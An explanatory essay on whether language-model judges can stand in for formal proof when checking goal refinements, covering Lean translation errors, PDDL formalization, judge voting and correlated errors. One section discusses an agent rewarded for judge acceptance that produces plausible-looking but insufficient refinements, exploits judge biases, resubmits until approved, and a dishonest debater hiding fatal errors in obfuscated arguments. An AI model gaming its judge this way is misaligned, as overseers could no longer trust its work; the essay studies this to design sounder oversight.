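By late 2026, formal checking was being used on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, with a Lean version, according to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse". Lean checks whether the steps of such a proof fit together, so nobody has to rely on a model's judgement of that. People still have to read the formal statement and its definitions and agree that they express the conjecture.

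The formal statement of an engineer's goal is harder to check than that of a famous conjecture, which many experts know how to state. Liu and colleagues note that a competition problem in a standard test set takes at most 20 lines to state formally, while a scheduling lemma, with its definitions and assumptions, often takes several hundred.

Tao and Xu measured how often a translation has the wrong meaning. They asked six language models to judge whether each of the 289 statements their system had proved meant the same as the original problem. At least half the judges accepted 252 of them, so about 13% of the machine-checked proofs apparently proved the wrong statement. The judges unanimously accepted only 124. A simpler system, which did not check the meaning of its translations, proved 251 statements, and the judges rejected about 31% of those.

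These figures again depend on models' judgements, and GPT-5.2 agreed with each of the other judges on only 54% to 72% of statements.

Some of the errors are hard to see. One problem contains the expression k − 2c + 1, where k and c are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. With k = 1 and c = 1, the expression should equal 0, but Lean computes 1 − 2 as 0 and then adds 1, which gives 1. The formula looks right, and a proof about it can be valid, but the expression in that proof has different values from the intended one.

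Language models also have a poor record of translating into planning languages. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They call specification the bottleneck and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The lower figure matches a result for GPT-4o on Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024, so it is probably out of date.

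Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* that a planner could solve 9.7% of the well-formed problems that Llama 3.1 8B wrote before training, and 80.7% with training and feedback from the planner. However, the descriptions came from fixed templates, which are easier to translate than what people write.

A solvable translation can also be unfaithful. In one of the paper's examples, the model left out a road between two places, so a truck could not deliver its package. The planner found no solution, and its feedback led the model to add the road. That was the right repair because every problem in the test set has a solution. If there were really no road, the same feedback would encourage the model to add one anyway.

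None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 papers published up to April 2026 and found the same general pattern, that models write and repair formal notation well but struggle to get the meaning right.

### One misplaced bracket

The train-control goal shows how a small mistranslation can make an insufficient set of subgoals pass. The goal is that a train on any block eventually reaches the next one. If `On b t` means that the train is on block b at time t, a correct translation is:

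```lean
∀ b t, On b t → ∃ u ≥ t, On (b + 1) u
```

This requires that whenever the train is on block b, there is a time u, now or later, when it is on block b + 1. A careless translator might write this instead:

```lean
∀ b t, ∃ u ≥ t, (On b u → On (b + 1) u)
```

The second version requires only that the statement "if the train is on block b, it is on block b + 1" be true at some time u. In logic, an if-statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any moment when the train is not on block b satisfies the requirement, even if the train has rolled backwards.

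The train that shuttles forever between blocks 3 and 4 satisfies the second version, although it never reaches block 5. The second version also follows from the signal and moving subgoals alone. If the train is off block b at some later time, the statement is true at that time. If it stays on block b forever, the signal ahead eventually shows go and the train moves on, which also makes the statement true. A proof assistant would correctly accept this decomposition without the waiting subgoal, because the other two subgoals guarantee what the formula requires.

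One safeguard is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and ask the user to confirm it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) did this with rules for everyday plans. But if a model translates the formula back, it may well write "the train eventually reaches the next block" for either version, because that is what a person would obviously have meant.

A more reliable test is to try the formula on cases whose answers are already known. The correct goal is false for the shuttling train, so a translation that is true there must be wrong. This test works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

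Even a correct translation doesn't guarantee that the domain assumptions are true. An agent could still drop the waiting subgoal and complete the proof by adding an axiom that trains never roll backwards. Whether trains can roll backwards on this line depends on its gradients and their brakes, which someone has to check.

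## Whether a model's judgement can replace a proof

A proof assistant can settle whether lemmas are enough for a theorem, but only after somebody has written everything down in logic. Most projects never do this, so it matters whether a model's judgement will serve instead. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Formalizing most goals costs too much.
2. Checking a refinement is easier than producing one.
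3. Models now judge accurately enough.
4. Repeating the judgement removes most of the remaining errors.

There is good evidence that models can check some things easily and accurately, and that repetition helps. But much of that evidence comes from puzzles with explicit rules, which are easy to formalize, so nobody needs a model to judge them.

### What a sound checker costs

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models should propose plans and leave sound checkers to decide whether to accept them. A model writes a candidate plan, and a bank of critics examines it. "Hard" critics, such as the plan validator VAL, check correctness, including timing and the use of resources. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style. The system outputs a plan only if every hard critic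 accepts it, so any guarantee comes from the hard critics.

The hard critics need a formal description of the domain. People supply it once per domain, with a model drafting much of it, and then clarify each new problem once. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes a similar point about legislation, where one formalized set of rules can serve any number of later decisions. A railway that refines similar goals for every new line could reuse its description each time, whereas someone planning one dinner party would use it only once.

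The usual reply is that many goals have no sound checker. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) gives the examples of tasks that involve human emotion or ethics, where nobody can define a correct answer symbolically. It adds that a formal language limits which tasks one can express, and that PDDL can't handle chance, time or hidden information. Extensions of PDDL do cover durations and probabilities, which weakens that part of the objection. Yin similarly says that a checker can show that nothing is missing only if the property has a formal specification, which rules out most questions about the open world, such as a medical diagnosis.

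Kambhampati and colleagues partly concede this. They write that in real planning, such as NASA's, each critic can at best give a "no objection" certificate, which clears the plan from that critic's perspective. In their travel-planning example, one critic checks the budget and another the variety of attractions. With such critics, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about six times as many acceptable plans as the best earlier method, which had a success rate of 0.7%.

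A model also helped to list which kinds of critic the travel plans needed. That list is itself a decomposition of "this is a good trip" into properties that the critics can check one by one. If the list has no critic for visas, every critic can accept a trip on which the traveller is refused entry at the border. Someone therefore has to judge whether the listed properties are jointly sufficient for a good trip, and a model with light human supervision made that judgement.

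Formal methods don't remove the need for judgement either. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix software and prove the fix correct. A panel of language models audits the specifications, and the paper calls the panel's verdicts "evidence rather than proof".

Formal proof therefore still takes a lot of work for many goals, though for fewer than it used to, since models now write much of the formal notation. A good judge would be valuable for those goals, but this doesn't show that models are good judges.

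### Checking and producing

The idea that checking is easier than producing comes from the theory of computation. Finding a way to colour a large network may require an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that language models find it easier to check an answer than to produce one. If a model answers by recalling something similar, the difficulty of the computation makes no difference, and the model will criticize well only if its training included corrections as well as correct answers. GPT-4 fitted this description, as it was no better at judging graph colourings than at producing them. Later models fit it less well. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged plans in Mystery Blocksworld far better than it wrote them, so the claim that models can't verify plans is out of date.

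A more lasting objection is that a list of subgoals contains no evidence that it is sufficient, whereas a colouring contains everything needed to check it. A counterexample may be short and easy to check, but evidence that the subgoals are sufficient can be much longer. Kambhampati and colleagues mention the problem of deciding whether statements in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") entail a theorem. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise may search forever.

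Subgoals are easier to check when their author also supplies an argument that they achieve the goal. Van Lamsweerde's eleven-line proof of the train refinement takes a few minutes to follow, but most people would need much longer to find it. A judge who receives only the three subgoals must also find the argument, which is a large part of the author's job.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Whether a model's judgement can replace a proof depends on how many of the proposed refinements are bad and how many good ones the project needs. The figures below are illustrative, and only the first comes from data.

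Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of insufficient refinements and wrongly rejects 10% of sufficient ones. It receives 1,000 refinements, of which 27% are sufficient, the same share of decompositions that passed in RDTE, the dataset of everyday arguments. The judge accepts 243 of the 270 sufficient refinements and 73 of the 730 insufficient ones, so about 77% of the refinements it accepts are sufficient. If a goal model depends on ten accepted refinements and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are sufficient is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%.

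The project may still succeed despite an insufficient refinement, perhaps because no train on that line ever rolls backwards. The 7% is the chance that the goal model has the property that ten proofs would have established.

If both error rates fell to 1%, 97% of the accepted refinements would be sufficient, and all ten would be sufficient 76% of the time. Raising that 76% to 97% would require lowering both rates to about 0.1%. Better proposals would also help. If 80% of the proposed refinements were sufficient, then even with the original judge's 10% error rates, an accepted refinement would be sufficient 97% of the time, and all ten would be sufficient 76% of the time.

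In the tests on everyday arguments, no judge got both rates down to 10%. GPT-5 did far better on plans, but it was given every rule. The strongest models of late 2026 are very probably better at judging refinements than the models tested, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

A judge can be useful without being accurate enough to replace a proof. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. To help in this way, a judge only has to prefer good attempts to bad ones more often than not, without deciding whether any attempt is good enough.

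### Asking again

Asking the same model several times can work very well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The puzzle had 20 disks and took 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for one move at a time and repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong.

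If the model gives the right move with probability p, and the wrong votes all go to one alternative, the right move gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At one error per 1,000 answers, a single pass through the roughly one million moves would contain about 1,000 wrong ones. If an answer is accepted only once it leads by three votes, the formula gives a 99.9% chance that every move is right. In the actual run, every move was right.

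The formula assumes that votes are independent, and for this task they nearly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. When the system repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than would be expected from independent votes.

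The prompt also gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, and the researchers decided what counted as a step. The model never had to judge whether a set of steps was sufficient.

Models make occasional slips on other easy tasks too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Chance alone explains much of this drop, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed 89% of the time. The questions came from ones that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images, so these figures are a poor guide to error rates on refinements. But they suggest that a very capable model's verdict may change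 from one try to the next.

Repetition can't remove an error that the model makes every time. Kwok and colleagues measured how often their judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised this rate from 74.7% to 77.5%. They explain that averaging reduces random variation but leaves bias unchanged. Asking about three narrower criteria and combining the scores did slightly better, at 78.3%.

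One of their examples shows such a bias. Two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One compared the old and new results on the real database, and the other tested only on a database it had made. The judge's written reasoning reliably mentioned the difference but treated it as minor. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 runs.

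### Asking other models

Using several different models should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

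effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation (φ) of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

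Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more alike, and the panel was then worth only 1.9 votes.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because a strict judge can be right and still disagree with an answer key set by majority vote, as in the electronics example. But strictness can't explain all of them. Where all nine judges disagreed with the key, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", which strictness wouldn't produce. The panel was also worth only two votes on a test of choosing the better of two responses, which had definite right answers.

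The table shows how much this matters, using the 1,000 refinements and 10% error rates from the earlier illustration. Every judge on the panel now has to accept a refinement for it to pass. "Half shared" means 5% of the insufficient refinements fool every judge, while the rest of each judge's errors are independent.

| Judges who must all accept | Sufficient, accepted | Insufficient, accepted | Share sufficient | All ten sufficient |
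|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 243 | 73 | 77% | 7% |
| Three, independent errors | 197 | 1 | 99.6% | 96% |
| Three, wrong acceptances half shared | 197 | 37 | 84% | 18% |
| Three, identical errors | 243 | 73 | 77% | 7% |
| Ten, wrong acceptances half shared | 94 | 37 | 72% | 4% |

Three independent judges nearly solve the problem, although they reject 27% of the good refinements instead of 10%. Three judges with identical errors do no better than one. When judges share half their errors, the correlation between two judges' wrong acceptances is 0.47, not far above Kohli's average for errors in general. Ten such judges do worse than one, because each extra judge rejects more good refinements while the shared mistakes still get through.

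Requiring unanimity can also go wrong for technical reasons. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system for finding proofs in which every judge had to accept and a technical error counted as a rejection. Together, these two rules made the checking fail.

A second opinion is worth more if it rests on different evidence, such as a test result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) builds on Kohli's method and argues that average independence can hide the value of such evidence, because the evidence may matter only in a small set of close votes. For refinements, a simulation or a search for counterexamples could provide it.

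### An author rewarded for acceptance

The calculations so far assume that bad refinements are honest mistakes. An agent rewarded whenever the judge accepts has an incentive to find refinements that look sufficient, whether or not they are, and training may unintentionally encourage this. Even without such a reward, resubmitting until the judge accepts allows bad work to be approved, as in GPT-4's Blocksworld loop.

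*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers rate model judges on average performance, which can hide systematic weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers, that an answer's author could exploit. Its proposed protocol can use a model as checker only if the chance of passing a false claim stays within a fixed limit whatever strategy the author uses. An error rate measured on a fixed set of examples doesn't show that a model meets this condition, as a sound checker does.

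AI safety researchers have studied a version of this problem in debate, a proposed method in which two models argue about a question and a person judges. A debater can break a complex claim into simpler ones, and the argument continues on one of them until it reaches something the person can check. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, reports trying this with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

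*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that x is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one range does contain a factor. But finding out which one means factoring x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

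The debater's decomposition is jointly sufficient because x would be prime if no range contained a factor. A proof assistant would be right to accept the step. The error is in a subclaim that nobody can check. The equivalent in a goal model is a complete refinement with an unachievable subgoal somewhere below it, and usually no quick test would reveal the problem.

One remedy would be to make the author write out every step in a form that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this often fails because the full version can be far too long to produce, even when the model's argument is short.

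Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different debate rules. A "prover" splits the claim into subclaims, and an "estimator" states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the prover gains more if the estimate turns out to be further off in the stated direction.

The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth and the prover gains little. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate is off by about a hundredth.

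An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

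By this definition, a minimal refinement is as unstable as a decomposition can be. Every subgoal is necessary, so the goal is no longer guaranteed if any one of them fails, and ρ equals the number of subgoals. Backup subgoals would make the refinement more stable, but they are superfluous under the KAOS test for minimality.

The protocol also assumes joint sufficiency, because it relies on a mechanical rule that derives a claim's answer from the answers to its subclaims. For ordinary goals, the prover would have to add "these subgoals are enough" as another subclaim, and the estimator would have to estimate its probability.

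These theoretical results are about which behaviour the rewards favour on average, so they don't guarantee that any one verdict is right. The theorem in an earlier preprint also relied on a wrong definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Partial guarantees

Between a bare verdict and a full proof there are cheaper options, and they guarantee different things.

| Option | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
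|---|---|---|
| Ask for a counterexample | That a refinement is insufficient | Whether a refinement without a known counterexample is sufficient |
| Write down the assumptions | What the verdict openly depends on | Whether the list is complete and the assumptions are true |
| Formalize the critical refinements | That those refinements are sufficient as formally stated | The translation and all the other refinements |
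| Test the outcome | That the goal was met in the cases tested | Untested cases |

Asking the model for counterexamples mainly prevents wrong rejections, provided an engineer confirms each counterexample. Insufficient refinements still pass when the model finds no counterexample. In the illustration, if the model finds a valid counterexample to 90% of the insufficient refinements, 270 sufficient and 73 insufficient ones remain, so 79% of those accepted are sufficient, hardly more than before.

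An engineer can check assumptions that are written down, but the engineer should not be their author. Yin lists a failure called "trust recursion", in which a checker has to verify a condition that came from the model being tested.

Formalizing only some refinements makes sense because some failures do more harm than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar split for debate, with Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for vaguer ones. A railway could prove the refinements about signals and doors and leave "passengers feel informed" to judgement. Proving only some refinements does little for the goal model as a whole. If five of the ten refinements in the illustration had proofs, the chance that all ten were sufficient would rise only from 7% to 27%, so the benefit comes from choosing the five whose failure would do the most harm.

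Testing is the only one of these options that checks the goal directly. If 300 independent trials that resemble real use all succeed, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The trials may succeed because of something the subgoals don't include, as when OmniBot opened doors that weren't in the models' lists.

Where a real failure would do too much harm, engineers can test in a simulator, which Kambhampati and colleagues also allow as a critic. But a simulator contains its writer's assumptions about the domain. If its trains can't roll backwards, no number of trials will reveal that the waiting subgoal is missing.
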